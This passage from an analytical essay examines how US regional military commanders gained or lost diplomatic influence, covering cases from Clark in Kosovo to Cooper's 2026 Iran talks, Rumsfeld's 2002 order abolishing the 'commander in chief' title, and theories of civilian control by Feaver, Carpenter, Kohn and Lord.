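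Clark decided that his instructions still allowed an "assessment" of a ground war, and he kept his staff working on it. By May 31 they had a plan for an invasion on September 1 with up to 200,000 troops. He presented the plan to the Joint Chiefs, who gave no sign of support, and he tried and failed to get invited to a White House meeting where he could brief Clinton. The war ended before Clinton had to decide whether to invade.

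O'Hanlon thought that Clark's side had largely won the debate over stronger military options. The magazine's reviewer thought an invasion was never likely, but the magazine was devoted to air power, and its readers had reason to dislike a general who doubted that bombing was enough. In both accounts, Clark pushed at the limits of his orders but did not get the decision he wanted.

The reasons for Clark's early departure are still disputed. The reviewer thought he had probably lost the job because he campaigned for a ground war. The Pentagon said Cohen wanted General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to take over. Ralston's term was ending, and he could stay on active duty for only 60 days without a new command, according to DVIDS's *Cohen Announces New Chiefs Europe Korea Commands*, a Defense Department news story. Waiting for Clark to finish his term in July 2000 would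 have meant losing Ralston.

A private email supports that explanation. On July 8, 1999, Robert Tyrer (1999), a Pentagon official, wrote to the White House chief of staff that Cohen would recommend Ralston. Tyrer expected the handover to come "a month or two earlier" than Clark had planned and did not foresee a problem. He seemed more worried that the Army would complain about losing the post to an Air Force general. But the Clinton Library has withheld part of the email, and Cohen could have wanted both to appoint Ralston and to remove Clark.

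Journalists at the time disagreed about whether Clark had been fired. Time's Pentagon correspondent believed the official explanation, while a CBS News commentary described Clark as "fired and embarrassed". A defense analyst interviewed by RFE/RL (1999) thought the change might reflect conflicts over strategy in Kosovo. In September Cohen surprised Clark with a medal for his work in the war, which could have been sincere praise or an attempt to console him.

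Clark's replacement showed civilian control, whatever the motive for it. Shelton told Clark by telephone that he would be replaced, and Clinton then asked NATO's secretary-general to release him, according to DVIDS's *NATO Appoints Ralston Next European Commander*. Clark's victory, fame and additional post at NATO did not let him keep his command for even a few extra months.

### Fallon, Harris and Holsey

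Admiral William Fallon resigned as head of Central Command in March 2008 after Esquire magazine portrayed him as the main obstacle to a war with Iran. Fallon said reports of a gap between his views and George W. Bush's policy had become a distraction. Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the gap a misperception but accepted the resignation.

Fallon's critics could say that he was making his own policy toward Iran, while his admirers could say that he was punished for candor. Both interpretations assume that he and Bush disagreed, which Fallon and Gates denied. Bush did not attack Iran, but other officials also opposed a war, so there is no good reason to credit Fallon with that outcome. The resignation does show that even the appearance of a separate policy could end a commander's career.

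As head of Pacific Command, Admiral Harry Harris spoke bluntly about China's construction of artificial islands in the South China Sea. In April 2016, Navy Times, citing unnamed defense officials, reported that the White House had told military leaders to say less about the dispute there before Obama met China's president, Xi Jinping. Harris denied any disconnect between his command and the White House.

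If the report was accurate, the White House could quiet a commander, at least for a few weeks. It also evidently thought his words could affect a meeting between two presidents, an influence few ambassadors have. Harris kept his command for another two years and then became ambassador to South Korea.

The reasons for Admiral Alvin Holsey's departure are even less clear. In October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Holsey would retire at the end of the year, after about a year at Southern Command. Commanders usually serve about three years. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Holsey had raised concerns about the military's strikes on suspected drug boats. A Pentagon spokesman denied that Holsey had any hesitation about the mission, and Holsey gave no public reason at the time. The strikes continued after he left.

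If Holsey did object, he lost, and the civilians kept their policy. That would count as civilian control even if his objections were right. The 2025 law requiring presidents to explain a commander's early removal may clarify some future cases, but it might not apply to an officer who agrees to retire.

### Commanders whom the president sent to negotiate

In 2026 Donald Trump openly gave regional commanders diplomatic work. On February 6 Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command joined indirect talks with Iran in Oman about its nuclear program, the first time the United States had brought its top commander in the Middle East to these talks. Cooper wore his dress uniform, and an American aircraft carrier and other warships were in the Arabian Sea. But the main American negotiators were Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, and Jared Kushner, his son-in-law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's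 *Iran and U.S. hold indirect talks in Oman*. If anyone had displaced the State Department's career diplomats, it was these two civilians rather than Cooper.

The Daily Herald's *Trump turns to US military leaders for diplomatic efforts on Iran* included several interpretations of Cooper's role. Elisa Ewers, a former national security official under Bush and Obama, thought it showed that the administration had devalued skilled diplomats and relied too much on the military. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department counselor under Bush, thought it was less of a break with the past. He said that American generals had taken part in arms control talks with the Soviet Union and that presidents had long used unusual emissaries they trusted.

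Ewers and Cohen could both be right, since presidents may have done this before and it may still be a bad way to use diplomats. O'Hanlon thought Cooper was there to "signal resolve and to intimidate". Michael Singh, a former White House official, thought Cooper's expertise mattered more, because Witkoff and Kushner were generalists and Cooper could call on people able to assess Iran's technical offers. The White House did not explain its choice.

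Cooper was still doing his military job. On February 26, when American and Iranian officials held another round of talks in Geneva, he briefed Trump on options for attacking Iran, according to ABC News' *Top Mideast commander briefs Trump on military options on Iran* (2026). An ambassador can warn a foreign government that force is possible, but Cooper was one of the people who would use it, which probably made him more useful to Trump at the talks in Oman. His military role may also have made a deal harder, since Iran's foreign minister said afterward that any dialogue required the Americans to refrain from threats.

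Cooper also met the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, three times in 14 weeks. They met in Jeddah on August 13, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Saudi crown prince, CENTCOM commander discuss regional tensions* (2026), and again on September 14. Nawal Jeles (2026) reported in *Saudi crown prince, U.S. military commander discuss defense ties, regional security* that their third meeting was in Riyadh on November 19, a day after Cooper saw the Saudi defense minister.

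The September meeting is the most informative. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, had just seized high ground above the strait at the mouth of the Red Sea, and drones launched from Iraq had knocked out an important Saudi pipeline. The Trump administration was reluctant to join the fighting in Yemen directly. Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief meets Saudi Arabia's MBS amid Houthi gains in Yemen* (2026) reported that Central Command was instead offering intelligence on the Houthis, help with targeting and advice on air defense.

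These meetings are good evidence of access. A ruler under attack had good reason to see the officer whose command could help him find targets and shoot down drones. But Cooper offered this help within limits set by Washington. The published accounts, mostly from Saudi state media, are too general to show whether he displaced a diplomat.

General Alexus Grynkewich, who leads both European Command and NATO's forces in Europe, had a narrower diplomatic task. In February 2026 he joined talks in Abu Dhabi on the war in Ukraine and helped restore high-level contact between the American and Russian militaries for the first time in four years. This was much closer to a commander's ordinary work than Cooper's appearance in Oman, because the agreement concerned contact between officers. Cohen thought Trump's use of generals was less unusual than his use of Dan Driscoll, the civilian head of the Army,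 to negotiate with Ukraine.

### Why public quarrels are a poor sample

The cases differ in what the commander wanted and in how much anyone can prove.

| Case | What was at stake | Who had authority | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair, April 1999 | White House wanted a warning to Wiranto; Blair was friendlier | National Security Council | State Department reportedly sought a correction | Cable quoted by reporters; correction from Nairn alone |
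| Blair, September 1999 | Warning to Wiranto; no known dispute | President | Blair delivered it | Declassified cable |
| Blair, April 2000 | Visit to Jakarta; Gelbard objected | Deputies committee | Visit went ahead, with conditions | Interviews with both men |
| Clark, 1999 | Preparing a ground war in Kosovo | President and NATO allies | No invasion; Clark left early | Memoir and official documents; motive disputed |
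| Fallon, 2008 | Reported disagreement over Iran | President | Fallon resigned | Public statements; disagreement denied |
| Harris, 2016 | Public criticism of China | President | White House reportedly imposed limits | Unnamed officials; Harris denied a split |
| Holsey, 2025 | Reported doubts about boat strikes | President and defense secretary | Holsey retired early; strikes continued | Unnamed officials; Pentagon denied doubts |
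| Cooper, February 2026 | Iran talks; no known dispute | President | Cooper attended; no deal that day | News reports |
| Cooper, August to November 2026 | Military help for Saudi Arabia; no known dispute | President and defense secretary | Three meetings with the crown prince | Mostly Saudi announcements |
| Grynkewich, February 2026 | Contact with Russia's military; no known dispute | President | Contact restored | US military statement |

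The 2000 visit is the only clear case of a commander getting his way over an ambassador's objection, and none of the cases offers good evidence that a commander defied a president's direct order. A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading because only some disputes become public.

Suppose commanders and ambassadors disagree 100 times in a year. In 80 cases the ambassador expects to lose and gives way without telling anyone. The other 20 go to Washington and reach the newspapers, and the ambassador wins 12 of them. Commanders have prevailed in 88 of the 100 disputes, but a newspaper reader would think that ambassadors usually do. The coverage would be the same if commanders had given way in the 80 quiet disputes instead and prevailed in only eight overall.

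Dismissals mislead in a different way, because people notice when a four-star officer leaves early, but a commander who persuades the president in private appears to be carrying out the president's policy. The cases of civilian control therefore probably include too many commanders who lost. Priest's choice of Blair's trip may have had the opposite effect, because she was looking for examples of commanders' growing power.

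A fairer test would be to choose the embassies first, as Lugar's staff did, and then ask each ambassador and regional commander about every serious disagreement in the same year. The officials would need to include disagreements they settled by telephone and proposals they dropped because they expected the other side to object.

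## The 2002 order that ended the title "commander in chief"

On October 24, 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's secretary of defense, took the title "commander in chief" away from all the regional commanders. He did not change their legal powers, so the order may be a test of how much the title itself had contributed to their influence.

### A title older than the commands

The Navy used the title "commander in chief" long before the United States had regional commands. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *USFFC History*, the head of the Atlantic Fleet held the title from 1906 until 1923, when a reorganization abolished it, and again from 1941 to 2002. The heads of the first unified commands also took the title. *History of the Unified Command Plan* (Drea, Cole and colleagues, 2013), the official account from the Joint Chiefs' historians, describes a Commander in Chief, Pacific,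 and a Commander in Chief, Far East, dividing up islands in 1946.

The powers that came with the title were not fixed. Before Pearl Harbor, the Commander in Chief, United States Fleet, had operational command of the Atlantic, Pacific and Asiatic Fleets only when they operated together. President Franklin Roosevelt then issued an order that made the office far more powerful without changing its name. It gave the holder "supreme command" of the Navy's operating forces and made him directly responsible to the president, under the general direction of the secretary of the Navy. Admiral Ernest King took up these duties on December 30, 1941, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Admiral Ernest J. King*.

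### From the June draft to the October order

The Department of Defense later released its file on the decision, *The Title "Commander in Chief"* (2002). On June 17, 2002, Rumsfeld's office sent a draft order to six officials and gave them two days to comment. They included General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and William Haynes, the department's general counsel.

The Pentagon's personnel office thought Bush might have to act before Rumsfeld could change the title. Under section 601 of Title 10, the president designates the "positions of importance and responsibility" that three- and four-star officers hold. The department's practice had been to ask the president to change the title of such a position before anyone used the new one. In an opinion for the office, Haynes advised that Rumsfeld could change the title on his own authority.

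Haynes first noted that section 164, the statute that sets out the commanders' powers, already called them commanders, which suggested to him that "in chief" was "merely honorific". Bush had also dropped the phrase from the latest Unified Command Plan and from his recent nominations of commanders and their deputies. Haynes then argued that the secretary's general authority over the department, under section 113, included deciding how to address subordinate officials.

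Haynes also considered and rejected the best argument against acting alone, which was that a title might be so central to a position that only the president could change it. He reasoned that the president's duty was to designate positions and that a title merely identified them: "A change in title would not alter the position."

This makes it hard to claim that the order reduced the commanders' powers. Reducing them would have altered the position, and Haynes's case for leaving Bush out would have been much weaker. But Haynes was answering a question about American law, and a title with no legal force might still impress a foreign defense minister, who was probably unfamiliar with section 164.

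Three of the titles also raised a legal problem with foreign governments, because they belonged to commands that the United States had created with other countries. These were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which it runs with Canada, and the United Nations Command and Combined Forces Command, both in South Korea. The international agreements for these commands used the words "commander in chief". Haynes thought that the agreements did not require the title and that changing it would have no substantive effect, but the United States could not change a treaty for another country without its consent.

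Haynes therefore suggested telling the treaty partners about the change and perhaps asking them to amend the agreements. In the meantime, Rumsfeld could let the officers keep the old title for international business. Bush's plan already did this for NORAD by making one officer both "Commander" of Northern Command and "Commander in Chief" of NORAD.

Myers, who had held the title himself as head of Space Command, sent Rumsfeld an order to sign. The file includes a crossed-out draft whose wording closely follows Myers's covering memo, so it may be the version he submitted. The draft cited the Constitution and renamed the officers "combatant commanders". The order that Rumsfeld signed was shorter. It reserved "commander in chief" for the president, ended the use of "CINC" for military officers, and listed new titles for the heads of 12 commands:

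- **Unified commands:** Northern, Southern, Joint Forces, Pacific, European, Central, Transportation, Special Operations and Strategic Commands.
- **Other commands:** United Nations Command, Combined Forces Command and NORAD.

Each officer became simply "Commander" of their command. Rumsfeld included the three international commands without mentioning the transition that Haynes had suggested. To spare taxpayers any undue cost, Rumsfeld let headquarters use up their old stationery and keep their old signs until the next regular maintenance.

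The head of the Navy extended the change below the unified commands, to the admirals in charge of the Atlantic Fleet, the Pacific Fleet and US naval forces in Europe, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command.

### Constitutional tidiness or a demotion

Myers told Rumsfeld that the change would restrict the title to the president and avoid confusion. The signed order repeated the rule but left out these reasons. Both are plausible, since the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and by 2002 the Pentagon was using the same title for an admiral commanding a fleet and for that admiral's superior at Pacific Command.

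The order's scope also fits its stated purpose. It covered all nine unified commands, although only five had a region and nobody was worried that the head of Transportation Command had too much diplomatic influence. This is fairly modest evidence, because even if Rumsfeld had cared only about the regional commanders, he could hardly have argued that the Constitution let the others keep the title.

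The evidence that the change was a demotion comes mainly from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's Biggest Fight May Come From Within*, published in the months before the invasion of Iraq. The article described the change as one of several steps Rumsfeld was taking to centralize power, and noted that the commanders had become used to growing autonomy in their "diplomatic-style relationships" with foreign militaries. The newspaper had also obtained a draft of Rumsfeld's priorities, which included reasserting civilian control at the top of the Pentagon. But the only remark about the title that it attributed to him was that the nation has only one commander in chief, which he told aides privately and could have said for either reason.

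There is much better evidence that Rumsfeld wanted closer control of what the commanders did. CounterPunch (2004), summarizing a New York Times report, said he complained that too many of the regional commanders' existing war plans rested on outdated assumptions. General Tommy Franks of Central Command brought him successive versions of the Iraq plan over ten months. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Rumsfeld and his staff took an active part in that planning and pushed for a large role for special operations troops.

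Rumsfeld also reviewed the details of troop deployments. The Mail & Guardian cited a Time magazine cover story that opened with him reviewing a single deployment order, No. 177. Pentagon officials said defense secretaries normally approved such orders quickly. Ten days into the Iraq war, officers told Washington Post reporter Loeb (2003) that Rumsfeld and his aides had "micromanaged" the deployment and sent too small a force.

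Those officers had a reason to blame Rumsfeld, because the invasion seemed to have stalled when they spoke. But his admirers described much the same interference and thought it improved the plan. Brookings' *Rumsfeld Forges a Smart War Plan*, a commentary written before the invasion, praised him for challenging his planners and reportedly opposing early drafts that relied on huge numbers of troops.

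Rumsfeld also wanted a say in who held senior posts. In April, six months before the order, he asked an aide who decided whether the general running the Army's training command would stay on. "Is it just CINCs that I get involved in?" he wrote, and he asked about the services' internal posts too (Rumsfeld 2002). He evidently already had a role in extending commanders' terms and was thinking about a larger say over other posts. In the Miller Center's *Donald Rumsfeld Oral History*, a 2012 group interview, his spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, recalled that his office started looking closely at two-, three- and four-star officers in 2001. She said that nobody had done this for a long time and that it caused a fair amount of turbulence.

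By June 2006 two officers who had served as Rumsfeld's senior military assistant were in line for regional commands. General Bantz Craddock was to move from Southern Command to Europe, and Vice Admiral James Stavridis was to replace him at Southern Command, according to The Washington Times (2006). Such appointments gave Rumsfeld commanders he knew and presumably trusted. But they may not have weakened the commands, since foreign leaders might take a commander more seriously if he had worked in the secretary's office.

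Cole (2003) reported in *Leadership*, a short item on a military news website, that Rumsfeld also planned to cut regional commanders' terms from four years to two. This report is less reliable because Cole gave no source, and the Los Angeles Times had instead reported a plan for two-year terms for the heads of the services. One of the two may have confused the jobs.

### Signs that he was strengthening the commands

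Other decisions from the same period do not look like an attempt to weaken the commanders. On October 22, two days before he signed the order, Rumsfeld asked for options for buying joint command-and-control systems. One was to give the money directly to the combatant commanders, according to a Department of Defense (2002) memo. This would have made them less dependent on the services, which Smith had identified as their main weakness inside the Pentagon. Rumsfeld was only asking for options, but he would have had little reason to include this one if he wanted weaker commanders.

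The new Unified Command Plan, which Rumsfeld presented to reporters in April 2002 (Department of Defense, 2002), also enlarged the regional commanders' areas. European Command got Russia and the new Northern Command got Mexico, neither of which had previously been assigned to a command. Rumsfeld was probably not worried mainly about generals acting as diplomats, since he gave one of them responsibility for military relations with Moscow.

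Rumsfeld's civilian staff had started with a much more radical plan. According to Drea and colleagues, Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon policy official, proposed in the autumn of 2001 to merge neighboring commands into three that would cover the world. He thought this would force commanders to think globally. Myers and the commanders objected that the areas would be too big to manage and that the mergers would disrupt relationships with individual countries. The Air Force also wanted to preserve the regional commanders' "political-military" relationships.

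Rumsfeld did not adopt the three-command plan. The number of regional commanders stayed at five, because the new Northern Command took over Joint Forces Command's region, apart from the Atlantic, and Joint Forces Command became purely functional. Although Rumsfeld removed the title "commander in chief", he kept Southern Command as a four-star post, which civilian planners had considered downgrading. The Army, the Marine Corps and Southern Command had argued that only a four-star officer could deal effectively with Latin American military leaders. It is unclear whether this argument persuaded him, and the Army and Marines may simply have wanted to protect a senior job, but they evidently thought that rank mattered abroad.

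He was stricter about headquarters, telling the services that they could not use the new plan to justify more staff or another four-star position. Myers promised to staff Northern Command by cutting other headquarters by 15 percent. Whether or not those cuts were made, the regional headquarters that GAO counted kept growing for the rest of the decade.

Rumsfeld's planning reforms gave the commands more to do. He had promised to get rid of outmoded Cold War planning, but his revised strategy required planners to consider more contingencies and write more war plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *War Plans Meaner, Not Leaner*.

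In the Miller Center interview, Rumsfeld said that the services "don't run wars" but organize, train and equip the forces that the combatant commanders use to fight. This is a standard summary of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, and a man who resented the commanders' place in the system would be unlikely to talk this way. Taken together, his decisions suggest that he wanted commanders who were strong in relation to the services but answered closely to him. Dropping the title fits that aim, but he could have dropped it simply because he thought it belonged to the president.

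Even if the commanders lost influence to Rumsfeld, the State Department did not necessarily gain any. Senior diplomats complained to the Los Angeles Times that Rumsfeld was "freelancing" foreign policy. In September 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had doubts about the number of troops in the Iraq plan. Rumsfeld recalled that Powell called him before raising them with Franks, and that he told Powell to go ahead. Powell may only have been polite, but the call does not suggest that diplomats were taking over from the generals.

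### Why there is no clean before and after

In principle, one could compare the commanders' influence before and after October 2002. They had the same powers on October 25 as on October 23, so a large change in influence might show how much the title had contributed to it. The wider idea that people gain influence by using a powerful capability predicts little or no change, because the commanders still had the forces.

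If the commanders' influence had clearly fallen after the order, the title might have been helping them gain access to foreign leaders. But those leaders might instead have taken the order as a sign that Washington wanted them to deal with somebody else. The loss would then have come from Rumsfeld's apparent disapproval, and he could have caused it without changing the title.

A rise in influence would be harder to connect to the order, since it is hard to see how a plainer title would help a general. It would mean that something else had increased the commanders' influence by more than the title had ever added. If their influence did not change at all, that would be fairly weak evidence for the wider idea. It would also fit O'Hanlon's explanation that diplomacy was part of the commanders' assigned job, because Rumsfeld's order did not take that work away.

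O'Hanlon counted the loss of the title among the ways the Bush administration had reversed the commanders' rise. He was writing in 2003, only months after the order, when it was too early to measure any lasting effect. Rumsfeld's control over war plans and deployments better supports O'Hanlon's point, because it changed what commanders could do.

The comparison also lacks a sharp starting date. Bush had been using the new titles in official documents before the order. In November 2002, Nextgov's *Rumsfeld Sinks 'CINCs'; Joystick Generation; Talkin' Procurement* noted that defense leaders had recently been avoiding "CINC" in their speeches. Others, including Rumsfeld, took longer to stop using the title he had banned. In September of the following year, Rumsfeld (2003) tightened his control over the commanders by telling Myers to make sure that "no Service, CINC, or others" announced troop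 rotations or mobilizations on their own.

The wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, are a much bigger problem. Central Command ran both the war in Afghanistan, which began a year before the order, and the invasion of Iraq, which came five months after it. Any Gulf ruler with American troops on his territory in early 2003 needed to talk to Franks, whatever his title. If Franks had more access in 2003 than Zinni had in 1999, the war could easily account for the difference, and it could also have hidden any loss of access from the change of title.

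The wars also increased commanders' influence by making them more important to foreign governments, but reduced it by giving the secretary of defense more reason to supervise them. Congress later added money for training foreign forces, starting with section 1206 in 2006. A study comparing the late 1990s with the late 2000s would measure the effects of the wars and this funding along with the effect of the title change.

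Looking at commands farther from the fighting might not avoid the problem. Suppose the head of Southern Command had met Latin American presidents 20 times in 2001 and 12 times in 2003. The lost title might explain the drop, but so might the war in Iraq. The command might have had fewer ships and aircraft to offer because the Pentagon had sent them to the Persian Gulf, or presidents who disliked the invasion might not have wanted to be seen with an American general.

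No regional commander kept the old title, so there is no direct comparison to show whether losing it mattered. The head of European Command comes closest, because he lost "commander in chief" but was still NATO's supreme allied commander, an even grander title. Even if his standing had held up while that of the others fell, the title might not have been the reason, since the NATO post also gave him authority over allied forces in wartime, which would impress European governments whatever its title.

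The complaint about proconsuls outlasted the order. The Cato Institute's *Abolish AFRICOM, Then Keep Going* repeated the Washington Post's comparison with Rome 25 years after the newspaper made it. Cato, a libertarian think tank that favors a smaller military role abroad, used the comparison to argue for abolishing commands altogether. Because the Post article predates Rumsfeld's order, Cato's use of it is evidence that the commanders' reputation survived the change, but not that their influence did.

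## Theories of why influence grows, and the record of earlier proconsuls

Even a clean comparison of the years before and after the 2002 order would have shown only whether the title mattered. There are four main explanations for the rest of the commanders' influence. Commanders may gain influence because they are nearby and control things that foreign governments want. They may be doing work that civilian agencies have left undone. Presidents and defense secretaries may have delegated political work to them. Or commanders may want to run their own policies and work to get the freedom to do so.

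### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and presence | Influence rises and falls with what a command can offer, even where the embassy is strong | Foreign leaders ignore a well-equipped commander |
| Vacuum | Influence is greatest where diplomats are scarce, and shrinks when they return | Commanders are just as influential beside a fully staffed embassy |
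| Delegation | Influence follows civilian instructions and ends when civilians withdraw them | Commanders keep a political role after civilians tell them to stop |
| Autonomy | Commanders pursue aims their superiors do not share, and avoid supervision | Commanders hand political work back when they can |

Zinni fits all four explanations, since he had forces to offer, underfunded diplomatic colleagues, instructions to "shape" his region and a belief in the work. His case therefore cannot show which one matters most.

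If Congress doubled the staff of every US embassy in the Gulf and changed nothing else, the effect would depend on why commanders had gained influence. If they had been doing work that embassies lacked the staff to do, rulers would start taking some of their business back to the ambassadors. If their influence came from resources, rulers would still want to see the officer with the missile defenses. If Washington had delegated the work to them, commanders would carry on as before until someone there changed their instructions. Commanders who wanted autonomy would probably resist giving anything up.

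Nobody has run that experiment, but Butler's experience with Iraq comes fairly close. The Defense Department's eagerness to hand civilian jobs back to the diplomats fits the vacuum explanation much better than the idea that the department wants more political work.

### Supervision and punishment

Delegation and autonomy can look the same to an outsider because a commander does political work in both cases. In *Armed Servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver offers a way to tell them apart. He treats civilian leaders as employers and officers as the experts they hire. The employers need knowledge they don't have, which makes the experts' work hard to check.

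In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, so even a very busy general may be shirking. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, an essay that draws on the theory, counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press as shirking.

Feaver argues that obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish them. In a simplified version, a commander shirks if his gain from following his own policy (*g*) is greater than the chance that civilians will discover and punish it (*p*) multiplied by the harm the punishment would do him (*c*). If *g* is 10 and *c* is 40, he shirks when the chance of punishment is 20 percent, because *p* × *c* is 8, and obeys when it is 30 percent, because *p* × *c* is 12.

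Obedience is weak evidence of civilian control, because a commander who already agrees with the policy gains nothing by shirking and will obey even if nobody is watching.

Regional commanders are also harder to watch than officers in Washington. A defense secretary cannot sit in on a private meeting in Jakarta and has to rely on what the commander or an attaché reports. Better supervision may not solve the problem. In *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, Wood (2026) finds that closer oversight has had mixed results at best, though he studies the military services rather than the commands.

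Punishment is uncertain too. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two generals who they think were clearly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman fired MacArthur, but Clinton did not fire Powell. An officer deciding whether to shirk therefore has to consider how the president is likely to respond, as well as how serious the offense is.

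Feaver's theory covers officers and their civilian superiors, but not ambassadors. If the president wants a commander to overshadow every diplomat in the region, a commander who does so is working, not shirking, under the theory. Cooper's appearance at the Iran talks in Oman is an example of working, while Blair's campaign for Asian "security communities" was closer to shirking.

### Reputation and allies at home

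In Feaver's account, officers gain freedom when their superiors fail to watch or punish them. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) describes American agencies that gained it openly. Carpenter defines officials as autonomous when they do what they want and politicians accept it, even though the politicians would have preferred something else.

One of his examples is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own, over the opposition of Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, who had denounced the plan on the House floor two years earlier. Pinchot had since publicized his bureau's expertise and won over groups that agreed on little else, including women's clubs, ranchers and the Sierra Club. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees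 that Congress had not contemplated when it passed the 1905 law.

Carpenter thinks that an agency can do this only if it has a reputation for providing something that nobody else can, and supporters so varied that no single party or interest group controls it.

The Interior Department had neither, despite having plenty of money and legal authority. It distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, and a 1902 law gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West. Yet Carpenter considers it perhaps the weakest agency in American government before the New Deal of the 1930s. The Department of Agriculture, one of the smallest departments, did far better. The contrast counts against the simplest version of the resource explanation, that whoever has the most to spend has the most influence.

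Regional commanders easily meet Carpenter's condition about unique services, because no embassy can supply targeting intelligence or missile defenses. Political support is harder for them to secure, because many of the people who value a commander most are foreign. A Gulf ruler has no vote in Congress, although he can put pressure on a president by refusing the use of a base. Clark lost his command despite his fame after Kosovo.

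Commanders also have little time to build a reputation, since they usually serve for about three years. Harvey Wiley, a government chemist whom Carpenter compares with Pinchot, campaigned for a national food and drug law for 20 years. If reputation does help, it probably belongs more to the command and its long-serving staff than to the commander, which would explain why a ruler might readily receive a new commander.

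Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his study because the Constitution gives the president more authority over foreign policy than over domestic policy. His theory may therefore not apply to generals. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a review of research on the subject, treats autonomy as discretion that political leaders grant and limit. This view probably fits regional commanders better, because the president can remove them at any time.

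### The argument over eroding control

Civilian leaders may also grant so much discretion that they lose control. The historian Richard Kohn argued in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002) that this had happened. He judged control by the relative influence of officers and civilians over policy, and thought it superficial to ask only who signed the orders.

Kohn wrote that officers could win an argument before a decision was made by offering a narrow set of options, predicting disaster, leaking information or enlisting friends in Congress. They could also carry out an unwelcome decision so slowly that it failed. He was not predicting a coup and saw no conspiracy.

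He wrote that regional commanders had "effectively displaced" ambassadors and the State Department as the main instruments of American foreign policy, particularly in the Pacific, the Middle East and Central Asia. He added that the commanders' testimony could sway Congress and embarrass an administration.

Kohn did not show this displacement happening in any particular country. Most of his examples come from Washington, and many concern Powell. His account of the Kosovo war even counts against it, because he described Clinton as almost cut off from Clark, his commander there. Kohn also blamed distrust and misunderstanding for distorting Clark's communications with the Pentagon.

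Kohn combines the vacuum and autonomy explanations. He says that civilians were sometimes indifferent, deferential or ignorant, that officers sometimes felt they had to fill gaps in policy, and that some officers pursued influence deliberately. He also thought that four foundations of civilian control had weakened over a longer period: respect for law, a small peacetime force, reliance on citizen soldiers, and officers' own belief in obeying civilians (reprinted in Dombrowski 2005, *Naval Power in the Twenty-first Century*).

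One sign of the change was partisanship. In surveys Kohn cited, the share of officers who identified as Republicans rose from 33 percent in 1976 to 64 percent in 1998–99. In Feaver's terms, this shift could increase what officers gain by shirking under a Democratic president. But it cannot explain why Kohn found regional commanders so important in some places and not in others, since the commanders all came from the same officer corps.

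The most direct reply came from an Army colonel, Richard Hooker (2003), in *Soldiers of the State*. He pointed out that Clinton had cut the armed forces well below the level Powell recommended and had repeatedly put off buying new equipment in order to pay for operations, many of which the Joint Chiefs opposed. Hooker also thought Kohn had forgotten how much worse earlier generals had been, and listed seven who ran for president while on active duty, from Zachary Taylor to MacArthur.

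Powell himself had answered an earlier article by Kohn in *An Exchange on Civil-Military Relations*, published in The National Interest. He wrote that his civilian superiors had always known beforehand what he was doing, and that Dick Cheney, the defense secretary under George H. W. Bush, had shown that he knew how to fire generals, a fact "not lost on me". Powell had every reason to defend himself, but his remark about Cheney is almost exactly what Feaver's theory would predict from an obedient officer.

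Kohn and Hooker both used Bosnia as evidence. Kohn wrote that the military's priorities had shaped the 1995 intervention, including its large force, narrow mission and deadline for leaving. Hooker replied that American troops stayed far beyond the deadline. Both can be right, because Kohn was mainly describing how officers influenced the plan, and Hooker was describing a decision that civilians made later. A president can make every final decision and still be choosing only among options that a general wrote. Kohn's kind of influence is harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing which options never reached the president.

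The argument was still going on two decades later. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Are civil-military relations in crisis?* (2021), the scholars Brooks, Golby and Urben described a "quiet yet steady breakdown" in civilian control over the previous 30 years. *The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to them, called their allegations unsubstantiated.

In a joint article, *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), Feaver and Kohn say that most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. This suggests that some officers overstep without meaning to. GAO gave a similar explanation for why soldiers in Djibouti took their ideas straight to government ministries.

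### Lord's proconsuls, good and bad

Older cases are useful because they include officers with much more power than Zinni or Blair. In *Proconsuls*, Carnes Lord, a professor at the Naval War College, studies proconsuls from the Roman Republic to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He defines proconsular rule as "delegated political-military leadership that rises in the best case to statesmanship". This is much kinder than the usual sense of the word "proconsul", which he acknowledges refers to a powerful official who acts without authority or high-handedly.

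His definition also covers different people. *On Proconsular Leadership* (Lord, 2012) names 13 prominent American proconsuls since 1898, including diplomats, a future president and two intelligence officers. Only three are listed for what they did after the Goldwater-Nichols Act: Clark, Petraeus and Paul Bremer, the civilian who ran the occupation of Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Of these, only Clark is included mainly for his work as a regional commander. The book is therefore better evidence about delegation in general than about the job Priest described.

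Lord's best example of delegation is probably General Lucius Clay, who governed the American zone of Germany after the Second World War. According to *A review of Proconsuls* in the Claremont Review of Books, senior people in Washington, including General Omar Bradley, did not see how the West could hold out against the Soviet army and advised concessions. Clay insisted on keeping Berlin and helped save it with the airlift. He was also indispensable to the creation of a federal democracy in West Germany.

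Lord also gives Petraeus most of the credit for the improvement in Iraq after the United States sent more troops in 2007. He praises Clark for seeing earlier than his superiors that only a credible threat of force would defeat the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic.

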